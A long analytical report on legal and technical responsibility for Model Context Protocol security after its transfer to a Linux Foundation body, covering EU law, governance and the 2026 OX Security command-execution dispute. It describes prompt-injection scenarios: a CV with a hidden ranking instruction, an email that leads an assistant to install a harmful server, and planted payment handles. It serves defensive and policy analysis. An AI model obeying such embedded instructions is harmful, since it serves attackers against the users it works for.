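Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change what the system does. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the hiring agent to rank that applicant first. The agent's provider has to guard against this attack whether the weakness is in its own code or in an SDK. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires integrators to check the components they use.

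Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements and has a declaration to that effect. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a hiring agent that customers use only through a browser, but Article 15 still applies to it. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, however, and an assistant that pays a plumber's invoice is probably not one, so its seller would have no duty under that article.

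Anthropic also has duties as the developer of Claude. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not remove these duties.

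Developers can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The chapter partly covers tool connections. In its answer on agents, the European Commission says that a model's use of tools can determine whether it is classified as a systemic risk. The answer also lists several parts of the chapter that deal with autonomous capabilities and agentic use. Developers therefore have to consider what their models could do through the tools that people connect to them.

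This is not the same as keeping the connection secure, because the chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models and the risks from those models. It does not make anyone responsible for repairing an SDK. Most protocol flaws would also be too limited to count as systemic risks. A flaw that let someone steal a €2,000 payment would not qualify, but one that let attackers take control of agents running many power stations might. Then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all have reason to act if their models were involved, regardless of who owned MCP.

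The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Regulators can thus put pressure on Anthropic over its models, and the transfer of MCP did not affect that power.

### The new dates and the Commission's guidance

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 15 and 25(4), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

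| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | No change |

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act will start to apply nine days after the high-risk rules for hiring agents. A hiring agent that goes on sale before those rules apply, for example in November 2027, does not have to follow them until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent's developer may add tools every few weeks, so there could be disputes about which changes are significant.

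The amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The provisions to carry over include Article 15 but not Article 25, which requires a written agreement with component suppliers. Unless the Commission goes further, a supplier of closed-source components for an agent-controlled machine will not need such an agreement under the AI Act either, so the open-source exemption will make no difference for machinery.

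Official guidance on agents is still limited, and the Commission describes its views as preliminary. It has not created a separate legal category for agents, because it considers the existing definitions broad enough. In December 2025 it promised to issue guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). For agent protocols, such guidelines would be most useful if they settled whether the operator of a free remote server has any obligations to a high-risk provider whose agent connects to it without a contract.

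## Who controls a protocol after it is transferred

Several duties in EU law depend on who controls a protocol, whose name it carries and who supplies its engineers. For MCP, these are different parties. The formal owner is a company that the Linux Foundation uses to hold software projects, and a board of paying members controls the money. Eight people decide what goes into the specification, and at least three of them work for Anthropic.

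### The legal owner

The project's legal name is "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC", according to its governance page. LF Projects is a Delaware company, and each project it holds is a separate "series", or compartment, according to the company's policies.

Under Delaware law, a series can own assets, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. If the company keeps separate records for each series and gives public notice of the arrangement, someone with a claim against one series cannot collect from the others or from the company as a whole. Few courts outside Delaware have had to decide whether to respect this separation. MCP's series might own little besides trademarks and accounts, which would limit what a person who won damages against it could collect. If Anthropic still owned the protocol, that person could collect from all of Anthropic's assets. The transfer therefore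 makes it more likely that the owner could not pay damages, although a claim against either owner would be hard to win.

An EU authority looking for the SDKs' steward under the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore turn to the Linux Foundation, to LF Projects or, if EU law recognises it as a legal person, to the series itself.

Contributors keep the copyright in new code rather than transferring it to the series, and they license their work to everyone, normally under Apache 2.0. LF Projects has one clear power over the people who run MCP, since it must approve any change to the project's governance rules.

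### The board and its money

AAIF raises and spends money for MCP, but a separate entity legally owns the protocol. Older Linux Foundation funds work the same way. Under *The Yocto Project Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, the Linux Foundation's fund exists to "raise, budget and spend funds" for a project that is a series of LF Projects. The charter of LF Edge (2021), a fund for edge-computing software, lets a governing board manage the fund but leaves each project's governance to that project's own charter.

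According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) decides on investments, the budget, new members and new projects, while MCP has "full autonomy" over its technical direction. A later AAIF post is harder to reconcile with full autonomy, because it describes the board as beginning to set the governance structure for the foundation's projects. MCP has nevertheless kept the governance model it adopted before the transfer, with some additions.

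Companies pay for influence over the board. The fees below, from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Fee | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each, for at most eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | None listed |
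| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | Free | None, and no vote |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight platinum places. At these prices, they and the 18 gold members that The Stack counted at the launch would pay $6.4 million. Total membership had reached 305 by October 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The $6.4 million would cover about ten repairs the size of the earlier €500,000 example, but the membership terms do not reserve any of it for security. The money also belongs to the fund, so a victim who sued MCP's series might be unable to claim it.

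The board could pay an engineer to write a fix, but MCP's maintainers would still decide whether to accept it. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* points out that an AWS or Bloomberg engineer cannot get a proposal into the specification by appealing to their company's platinum seat. The same eight companies each have a seat on AAIF's Technical Committee, which an Anthropic employee chairs. This committee reviews projects that want to join the foundation, so it has more say over which protocols AAIF takes on than over how MCP's maintainers fix the code.

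### The people who decide

In July 2025, more than four months before the transfer, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced formal ranks for MCP's maintainers and a procedure for anyone to propose changes to the specification. Maintainers run particular parts of the project, such as an SDK. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals and can overrule maintainers by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision by either group.

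Both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. They also belong to the core group, whose other members are Peter Alexander of Anthropic, Clare Liguori of AWS, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent and Paul Carleton. Members hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for a competitor can therefore remain a maintainer, and Anthropic has no right to name a replacement.

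The group has changed since the transfer. Three core maintainers joined in January 2026, including Alexander, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion to lead maintainer and Liguori's appointment. Nick Aldridge was on Model Context Protocol's list of core maintainers in May but had left the group by December. Rival companies have gained influence among the core maintainers, but the only new lead maintainer is another Anthropic employee.

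| Decision | Who takes it | Linux Foundation's role |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a repair to an SDK | That SDK's maintainers, subject to veto | None |
| Change the specification | Core maintainers, subject to the leads' veto | None |
| Appoint or remove a core maintainer | Either lead maintainer, acting alone | None |
| Replace a departing lead maintainer | The remaining lead, or the core maintainers if none remains | None |
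| Change the governance rules | Lead maintainers propose; two-thirds of core maintainers must agree | LF Projects must approve |
| Pay for a security audit | AAIF's governing board | Hosts the fund and must approve some changes to how it works |

Under the Model Context Protocol's contributor rules, lead maintainers hold the position for life. If one leaves without notice, the other lead or the core maintainers must determine that the person cannot continue. Only the two leads can propose a change to the rules, and it needs a two-thirds vote to pass. That takes six of the current group of eight, so the three known Anthropic employees could block a change by voting together.

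None of these powers lets anyone order another person to repair a flaw. A lead maintainer can overturn a decision to leave a flaw alone and remove a core maintainer who obstructs the repair, but cannot make a volunteer write code. An employer can require this of its staff, so Anthropic can tell its engineers to spend the week on an SDK flaw, and AWS can tell Liguori the same. That authority comes from employment contracts, which the transfer did not affect.

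### Who owns the name

The trademark records don't fully match the Linux Foundation's statement in December 2025 that it held the protocol's trademarks. Anthropic registered the protocol's full name and a shorter mark, which the US entries spell "MPC". *MPC Trademark*, a directory's copy of the register entry for software, records an assignment of ownership on 18 March 2026 and now lists LF Projects beside Anthropic. The *MPC Trademark* entry for online services shows the same change.

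It is less clear who owns the full name. *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL Trademark* lists only Anthropic, but that copy dates from February 2026, before the assignment of the shorter mark. CIPO's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL* (2025), an entry from Canada's trademark office, still listed Anthropic as the applicant in June 2026. A company can transfer a trademark before anyone updates the register, so these entries do not disprove the foundation's statement. However, someone relying on the public registers could still think Anthropic owns the full name.

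Owning the MCP name adds little risk under EU product law while nobody monetises the SDKs, but it gives the owner some power over the maintainers. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) argues that open governance requires neutral control of trademarks, because ownership by one company creates an imbalance. If MCP's maintainers refused to correct a dangerous flaw, the foundation could in principle let other developers publish a corrected version under the MCP name. This would be drastic, and the foundation might need Anthropic's cooperation if the company still owned some of the marks. MCP's full name is also on the US supplemental register, which is for descriptive names and gives weaker protection than the principal register.

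### Where security reports go

A researcher who finds a flaw in MCP reports it privately through GitHub, on the affected repository's page. According to Model Context Protocol's summary of its security policy, the affected SDK's maintainers then check whether other official SDKs have the same flaw. This is sensible because the SDKs implement the same rules and often share the same mistakes. If the Python SDK's maintainers released a fix before the TypeScript SDK had one, attackers could study it and attack applications built on the TypeScript SDK the same way. The maintainers are therefore supposed to release fixes and public warnings together. If the flaw is in the specification, they discuss it with the specification's maintainers.

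The summary covers flaws in the specification and official SDKs, including login bypasses, access token leaks and cases where one customer can reach another's data. It sets no deadline for fixing them.

Anthropic had a larger role under an earlier security policy, found in an undated copy of Model Context Protocol's repository of sample servers. Under that policy, researchers reported flaws in Anthropic-maintained SDKs through the company's programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, and its bug bounty programme covered those SDKs. The repository's later *Security Policy* sends SDK reports to GitHub and does not mention a bounty. The sample servers never qualified for bounties, but the later policy also excludes them from vulnerability reporting. Developers are supposed to treat them as teaching examples, though some may copy the code into real products.

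If the donation led Anthropic to drop its bounties, this is the clearest sign in MCP's documents of a donor withdrawing an incentive for security. Researchers have less reason to look for flaws if nobody pays them. But the earlier text has no date, so Anthropic may have dropped the bounties while it still owned the protocol. The new procedure is also broader, covering every official SDK rather than only those that Anthropic maintained.

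MCP's 2026 roadmap mentioned a vulnerability disclosure programme run through the Linux Foundation, but only as a possible later project for the community. If the foundation ran one, it would learn about flaws earlier and might take on more of a steward's reporting duties.

### What MCP does not count as a vulnerability

The security policy also lists behaviours that the maintainers consider intended. One of the most common involves servers that run on the user's own computer. With a method called stdio (standard input and output), the client application starts the server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it directly. In the plumber example, the mailbox server might run this way on the customer's laptop.

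The maintainers reason that a malicious server can already run code on the user's laptop, because the user's application started it. The server can read or delete files without exploiting any flaw in MCP. The SDK therefore does not try to protect the client and server from each other. If one only crashes or freezes the other, the maintainers treat it as an ordinary bug. They will still consider a security report if the same code is reachable over a network or lets a program escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation themselves.

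This is a normal way to draw a security boundary, and a local program poses much the same danger whether or not it uses MCP. But this boundary depends on users and developers knowing that adding a local server means running a stranger's program. Researchers challenged the maintainers' view of such behaviour in a 2026 dispute over command execution.

If a protocol's maintainers classify a behaviour as intended, they have no reason to publish a security advisory, so an integrator that searches vulnerability databases may find nothing about it. The integrator may still have to guard against that behaviour in its own product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

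### Security groups and the removal of features

MCP has a Security Interest Group, which Delimarsky co-leads. Model Context Protocol describes it as the first stop for security topics. Its members study new threats, write guidance and help researchers reach the right maintainer. They also consider problems that a single bug report may miss, such as a server that changes its tools after the user approves it. Anyone can join, and the group holds a monthly call.

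The Security Interest Group cannot order a repair. It passes work to the responsible group, such as the authorisation group for problems with login tokens or the transports group for encrypted connections. For shared decisions, Thompson proposed naming overseers who are both knowledgeable and independent. The Security Interest Group has the knowledge but is less clearly independent, because one of its leaders is also a lead maintainer, and new groups and their leaders need sponsorship from two core maintainers or one lead maintainer.

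The deprecation policy sets a twelve-month minimum, so a feature deprecated in the release of 28 July 2026 would have to stay in the specification until at least 28 July 2027. Maintainers can warn developers or change an SDK's defaults sooner. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would have removed such a feature faster as owner, because its business customers also want stability.

### How Agent2Agent differs

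By contrast, the March 2026 governance file for Google's A2A gives final authority to a steering committee with eight seats, all held by companies.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Final technical authority | Two lead maintainers | Majority of the steering committee |
| Who holds the seats | Individuals | Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM |
| How they change | Leads appoint and remove core maintainers; leads serve for life | Each company appoints and replaces its own employee |
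| Donor's position | No company seat, but its employees are both leads | One vote in eight |
| Who appoints ordinary maintainers | Core maintainers | Steering committee |
| Who sets the rules for security reports | The project's maintainers | Steering committee |

Google alone cannot approve or block a repair to A2A. At least four of the committee's eight members must attend a meeting for it to make decisions, and three votes are enough if only four attend. An electronic vote needs five of the eight. K, the extra effort of getting a donor's repair accepted after a transfer, should therefore be higher for Google than for Anthropic, whose employees can approve a repair to MCP themselves. But the companies behind a decision are easier to identify in A2A, because each committee member votes on behalf of a named employer.

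These arrangements may soon change because the committee has to choose a permanent structure. The new structure takes effect 18 months after the project began unless the committee picks another date. If the project began with Google's donation on 23 June 2025, the default date is 23 December 2026. A2A has shared AAIF's governing board with MCP since August, but this alone did not give the board control over A2A's code.

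Both projects leave much of the security work to integrators. A2A's *Security Guide* for its SDK for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, makes the application's developer responsible for login checks, permissions, encrypted connections and keeping customers' data separate. A committee of companies runs A2A and individuals run MCP, so the similarity suggests that this division of work results more from how SDKs are used than from who runs the protocol.

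### Two readings of continuity

MCP's governance can be seen as reassuring because the people who know the protocol best still run it and have administrator access to its infrastructure, and Anthropic still pays some of their salaries. Reports of a serious flaw would go to the same engineers as before the transfer. With K close to zero, a donor that uses the protocol enough itself would keep fixing it.

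The other reading is that Anthropic has given up formal ownership but kept most of its influence. Its employees can veto a fix that would be inconvenient for Claude, and the Linux Foundation has no power to overrule them on technical matters. An authority or a victim who approached the owner would reach LF Projects, which does not write the code. Anthropic could say that the maintainers act as individuals. That argument might fail under the Commission's test of primary control, but a claimant would first have to gather evidence about who directs the work.

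The documents support both readings because they show who may use a power but little about whether anyone does. A lead maintainer who had never used the veto could still influence every vote, because colleagues would know it was available. Evidence of vetoes, rejected fixes and instructions from employers would be more informative than the documents. MCP's rules require maintainers to record decisions and the discussions behind them on a shared chat server, but conversations inside Anthropic leave no such record.

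A change in Anthropic's priorities would be a better test of the arrangement. If the company moved both lead maintainers to other work, they would keep their titles and vetoes but might have little time for the protocol. When Anthropic owned the protocol, it could have put other engineers in charge the same day. Now it would have to persuade the leads either to step down or to bring in new core maintainers, and the Linux Foundation could not appoint replacements either.

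## The 2026 dispute over command execution in the Model Context Protocol

In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs start local servers by running whatever command an application's settings contain. Outsiders who can change those settings can take over the computer the application runs on. Anthropic had already told OX that the behaviour was expected, and the SDKs did not change. OX first contacted Anthropic four weeks after Anthropic transferred MCP to a foundation, so the case is a natural test of whether the transfer made anyone less willing to fix a flaw.

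### How a setting becomes a command

To start a local server over stdio, the client application needs the program's name and any options, which it usually reads from a settings file. Cantina traces how the official Python SDK passes these fields directly to the code that starts the program. The SDK checks whether the program is an MCP server only after starting it, so a harmful command has already run by the time the check fails.

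According to Penligent, the danger begins when untrusted content, rather than settings written by the developer or user, reaches the code that launches programs. OX found several ways for this to happen. Some applications had a web page where visitors could add servers, in a few cases without logging in. Others no longer showed that option but still accepted it in network requests. Some coding assistants let outside text alter their settings file, usually after the user clicked to approve the change. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, permitted only certain programs, but OX bypassed both restrictions because those programs could run other commands.

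Suppose the assistant in the plumber example could edit its own list of servers. A fraudulent email might then lead it to add a harmful program as a new "server". The customer could lose every file on the laptop as well as the €2,000.

### What OX counted and what it estimated

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* opens with figures that rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Figure | What it measures | How OX got it |
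|---|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of affected software | Apparently the sum of several packages' download counts |
| More than 7,000 | Servers reachable from the internet | Count using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
| Up to 200,000 | Vulnerable installations in total | Extrapolation from the counted servers |
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran commands | Direct test |
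| 9 of 11 | MCP server directories that accepted a test entry | Direct test |
| 10 | Vulnerability records issued | List of affected products |

The download figure overstates the number of separate installations. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million downloads for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (which routes requests to different models) and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building servers). These add up to 152 million, but installing LiteLLM or FastMCP can also download the SDK, so a single installation may be counted twice.

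flyingpenguin puts the Shodan count at 7,374 servers. OX extrapolated from the servers it found to reach 200,000, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX's disclosure does not set out the calculation, and other writers soon dropped the distinction. In bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the estimate became more than 200,000 "public servers". Even VentureBeat ended its article by crediting OX with having documented 200,000.

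The vulnerability records are better evidence because each one names a product. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* has since extended the list to 12 numbered records and five products without a record number. All of them concern applications rather than an MCP SDK or the specification, so a search for flaws in the SDKs would miss this flaw.

OX had a commercial interest in the attention because it added detection of this pattern to the security software it sells. But nobody in the dispute denies that the SDKs run the commands they receive, and VentureBeat reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, separately confirmed the findings.

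### The reports and the replies

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | An MCP proposal asks client applications to show users the command before installing a local server |
| November 2025 | OX begins its research |
| 9 December 2025 | Anthropic transfers MCP |
| 7 January 2026 | OX first contacts Anthropic |
| About 16 January 2026 | Anthropic adds a caution about stdio to the security file |
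| 15 April 2026 | OX publishes its findings |
| 13 June 2026 | MCP's Security Interest Group publishes its first charter, which covers the isolation of local servers |
| 28 July 2026 | The new specification comes out |

Most public information about Anthropic's response comes from OX. VentureBeat found that the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on the record was "expected", and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. OX's report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, gives a fuller reply in which Anthropic says "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX also paraphrases Anthropic as saying that developers are responsible for checking inputs.

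OX probably described the position accurately, because MCP's own security policy also treats launching local programs as intended behaviour. The only change that followed the report was a note advising caution with stdio adapters. OX's researchers said the note fixed nothing. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat it was a meaningful step but still argued for a stronger default.

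Other developers gave OX answers similar to Anthropic's. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, said that application authors must check untrusted inputs. FastMCP's maintainers said that the specification required starting a program. Cursor, a coding editor, pointed out that its users have to approve changes to the settings file. Google acknowledged the issue in its coding assistant, Gemini CLI, but planned no near-term fix. OX's advisory also lists projects from Amazon and NVIDIA among those whose makers rejected its report.

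### The case for leaving the launcher alone

The SDK has to be able to start any MCP server, whether it is a Python script, a compiled program or a package that the computer downloads when needed. It receives only a line of text, which doesn't show whether the developer or a stranger typed it. The application's code can distinguish the two because it determines which settings come from a web form.

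In a comment on the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a software developer argued that filtering the text would not solve the problem either. An attacker could write the harmful code in Python if the SDK allowed only Python, or put it inside a working server if the SDK allowed only commands that looked like servers. The developer said the makers of marketplaces and applications had to keep malicious entries out.

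On this view, anyone who can edit the settings file already has permission to run programs on that computer, so the SDK gives them no new permissions. *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2026), a practitioner's analysis, calls the position "defensible in isolation" but objects that it makes security depend entirely on the integrity of the settings and the controls in the client application.

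### The case for a safer default

OX replied that the same mistake had appeared in too many products to blame on individual developers. Rees agreed, telling VentureBeat that security engineers already know not to rely on thousands of developers to interpret a trust boundary correctly. In Calabresi's terms, a single change to each SDK might prevent the harm more cheaply than hundreds of separate repairs.

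OX proposed four changes:

- **Manifests.** The SDK would start only servers described in a file approved in advance.
- **A list of permitted commands.** The SDK would block high-risk programs by default.
- **An explicit opt-in.** Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before an application could build commands from changing inputs.
- **Checks by directories.** Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

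The list of permitted commands is the weakest of these. Flowise and Upsonic already had such lists, and OX bypassed them. flyingpenguin treats the Flowise case as proof that leaving security to application developers doesn't work, but the case is equally strong evidence against putting the same kind of filter in the SDK.

Manifests would help more with web applications, where a visitor could choose among approved servers but could not write a new command. They would help less with a coding assistant that can edit the manifest itself.

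The opt-in is harder to reject on technical grounds, because it would still let the SDK launch any command. Since the SDK cannot detect where a command came from, every developer would have to either register fixed commands or turn on the dangerous mode. Developers whose products let users add their own servers would turn it on, so for them it would be little more than a warning. It could do more for products such as DocsGPT and LettaAI, whose web pages offered only remote servers while the code behind them still accepted local ones. Their developers might have noticed the leftover code if they had needed to turn on the dangerous mode to keep it working.

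Anthropic therefore had a good technical reason to refuse a filter, but that reason does not apply to an opt-in. The main argument against an opt-in is that existing applications would stop working until their developers changed a line of code.

### Which products received fixes

OX's April table listed ten products. LiteLLM, DocsGPT and the AI application platform Bisheng had patches, and Upsonic had added a warning. OX had reported the flaw in the other six, including the coding editor Windsurf, but listed no fixes for them. By 1 May, according to VentureBeat, Flowise had also released a fix, while fixes for Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat remained unconfirmed.

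Windsurf was the most worrying of the unfixed products because a malicious web page could add a server and start it without a click from the user. Other coding tools required the user to approve a change to the settings at least once.

A "patched" product could still leave some users exposed. The makers of DocsGPT and LettaAI had repaired their own websites, but OX Security still listed the latest versions that people could install themselves as vulnerable. A company can update its hosted service in one step, while everyone who runs a copy has to wait for a release and then install it.

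The advisory does not date the individual reports, so it is impossible to compare how quickly the makers responded. OX began its research in November 2025, so makers with a fix ready by 15 April took at most about five and a half months. LangBot, a chatbot platform, was not in the April table but now has its own record for the same flaw.

The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to repair will cover such products from December 2027 if companies sell them in the EU.

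### Whether the transfer caused the refusal

OX's first report and Anthropic's refusal both came after the transfer on 9 December 2025, but this timing is the only evidence that the transfer mattered. Three other facts suggest that Anthropic would have given the same answer if it had still owned the protocol.

MCP's contributors had already assigned the problem to application developers. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) warned that attackers could hide harmful commands in server settings. The proposal, now final, requires applications with one-click installation to show the full command and obtain the user's approval, but it leaves the protocol itself unchanged. It covered only part of what OX later found, because a consent screen does not help when the attacker fills in a web form.

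Anthropic, the donor, also responded to the complaint about the protocol itself. OX wrote to Anthropic, and neither OX's disclosure nor the reports by VentureBeat and Tom's Hardware mention a reply from the Linux Foundation or AAIF. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the SDKs. Anthropic's employees could have approved a change without persuading anyone outside the company, so K, the extra effort of getting a repair accepted after a transfer, was close to zero.

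Google, LangChain and Cursor gave similar answers about software they had not handed to a foundation for agent protocols. Their replies are the closest thing to a control group, although their products depended on MCP's design and they had an interest in defending it.

That shared interest is a problem for defenders of foundations, who expect competitors to expose one another's mistakes. Google and Amazon both hold seats on AAIF's governing board, and both had projects with the same behaviour. If Anthropic had agreed that the SDKs were at fault, Google and Amazon would have found it harder to deny that their own projects were too. Neutral governance brings less scrutiny when all the large members have made the same choice.

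The transfer also did little to protect Anthropic's reputation. OX's title blamed "Anthropic's MCP", and Tom's Hardware and VentureBeat also named the company in their headlines. O, the loss a donor suffers only because it is the owner, was supposed to shrink after a transfer, but four months after this one the public still treated Anthropic as the owner.

A single case can rule out only a strong claim, such as that donors stop answering security reports once they give a protocol away. It cannot show how often transfers delay repairs. This case also came too early to rule out a gradual withdrawal, because a company planning one might still have been fully involved after four weeks. And since the two sides disagreed about whether there was a flaw at all, the case provides little evidence of how quickly maintainers fix a flaw that everybody accepts.

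### The Inspector flaw of 2025

An earlier flaw affected MCP Inspector, the project's official tool for testing servers. The tool could start local programs on request, and versions before 0.14.1 did not check who sent the request, so a malicious website could send one through a developer's browser. The maintainers released a version that required authentication in June 2025, six months before the transfer. This seems at first to show Anthropic behaving better as owner, but OX Security lists the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, as an instance of the same underlying issue.

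The two responses were consistent, however. The 2025 fix controlled who could use Inspector to start a program, but not which programs it could start. Inspector, like LiteLLM, is an application built on the protocol, and its maintainers did what Anthropic later expected LiteLLM's maintainers to do. The comparison would support the claim that accountability was diluted only if Anthropic had changed the SDKs' launching code in 2025 and then refused a similar change in 2026.

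### What the July 2026 specification moved to developers

By 1 May, Anthropic had adopted none of OX's proposals for the SDKs. The specification of 28 July did not settle the dispute either. Kale's and SC Media's accounts of it mention no change to how applications start local servers. Its stricter login rules don't address the problem, because MCP's rules for web authorisation do not apply to local servers that connect over stdio.

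The subject does at least have a forum in the Security Interest Group. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, from June, put the isolation of local servers within the group's scope and listed people from GitHub, Broadcom and Saxo Bank among its members. Both of the group's leaders worked for Anthropic. One of them, Paul Carleton, is also a core maintainer, which brings the number of core maintainers known to work for Anthropic to four out of eight. The group's agenda included the integrity of software that users install, but nobody had yet taken charge of it.

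The July revision did change who has to guard against other attacks. In earlier versions, the client and server opened a session, which the server used to keep track of later requests. Now each request carries all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a server can reply. This makes large services easier to run, but developers have to replace protections that sessions provided.

| Change | Benefit | New work |
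|---|---|---|
| No sessions | Requests can go to any copy of a server | Operators must check every request, not just the first |
| Handles, short strings that stand for work in progress | A task can continue across requests | Servers must check that a handle belongs to the person using it |
| Long-running tasks | Work can continue in the background | Servers must tie each task to a user's identity |
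| MCP Apps, interactive pages supplied by servers | Users can work inside the assistant | Client applications must contain malicious scripts |
| Standard login tokens | Companies can use their existing login systems | Servers must reject tokens meant for other servers |

Handles are the clearest example. A payment server might issue one for a payment awaiting confirmation. A fraudster could set up a payment and hide its handle in an email to the plumber's customer. If the assistant passed the handle on and the server did not check whose it was, the customer could confirm the fraudster's payment. Kale warns that tools that monitor only network traffic may miss such attacks, because a stolen or planted handle looks like any other valid one.

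Akamai also found a problem with requests repeating some information in both the header and the body. A security filter might approve a request based on the header, while the server acts on different instructions in the body. Sensitive data copied into headers may also leak, according to SC Media's summary of Akamai's report.

The revision also removed risks that came with sessions and server-initiated prompts, so it did more than pass old work to new people. Companies that run servers on a large scale gain the most from the revision. Cloudflare, one of these companies, has a seat on AAIF's board and supported the new version from the first day. This fits the idea that foundation members shaped the design, but such companies would have wanted the same changes from Anthropic. SDK maintainers could write some of the new checks, such as comparing the header with the body, once for everybody,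 but only the payment server's developer knows which customer started which payment.

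## Measurements and surveys of who fixes flaws and who knows their duties

The July 2026 specification left more checks to server developers, and the Cyber Resilience Act relies on manufacturers to check the components they use. Since 2025, researchers have scanned tens of thousands of MCP servers, and several organisations have asked companies what they know about the Act. Most of the publicly recorded flaws are in software that no foundation controls, and many companies do not know what the Act will require of them.

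### Which layer the flaws are in

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) sorted flaws by layer using the CVE database, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The search returned 119 records up to February 2026, but only 24 were confirmed flaws in Model Context Protocol (MCP) software. Many of the others used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a type of chip packaging.

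| Layer | Flaws among the 24 records | Who can repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | No separate category, but gaps in its rules contributed to 3 | MCP's core maintainers |
| SDKs | 5 | The SDK's maintainers |
| Servers | 11 | Each server's developer |
| Client applications | 8 | The application's maker |

Two of the three flaws that stemmed from the specification were in the TypeScript SDK, so the table counts them twice. Therefore, at most six of the 24 were in layers that moved to the foundation. One of these six let a malicious web page reach a server running on the developer's own computer, because the SDK lacked a protection that the early specification had not required. An omission like this can affect every server built with the SDK, so the upper layers matter more than the number of records suggests.

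The count also depends on who accepts the blame, since the records that followed OX Security's report all name applications rather than the SDKs.

Upstream changes could also prevent some server flaws. He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 to software that did not properly check its inputs. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 8,060 servers, reports that Python and TypeScript servers use libraries that help with such checks, while Go and Rust developers have to write their own. An SDK could supply these checks for them.

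Two studies examined the SDKs directly. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) compared all ten official SDKs with the specification and found 1,270 cases in which an SDK did not implement a clause. Many of these gaps may not be exploitable. The researchers reported three issues through MCP's security channel, and the maintainers confirmed all three. Of 20 further issues in the Python SDK, the maintainers marked 15 as ready for work and five as high priority. These responses suggest that the maintainers read the reports, but they don't show how long the repairs took.

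*MCPGuard* (2026) later confirmed 13 mismatches with the specification in a version of the Python SDK and 19 in a version of the TypeScript SDK. Two existing tools that test only running software detected none of them. An integrator could therefore run a standard test on its finished product and still miss a fault in the SDK.

### What the scans of servers found

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large scan. It collected 1,899 servers but analysed only the 583 with at least ten stars on GitHub, a measure of popularity. Larger scans followed in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) and *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026). The security company Trend Micro reported another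 in *Hunt Them All*.

| Study | Servers | Main result | Check for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | 7.2% had a general vulnerability | Checked how alerts were grouped, not whether attacks worked |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% required no login | 1 of 100 sampled was not an MCP server |
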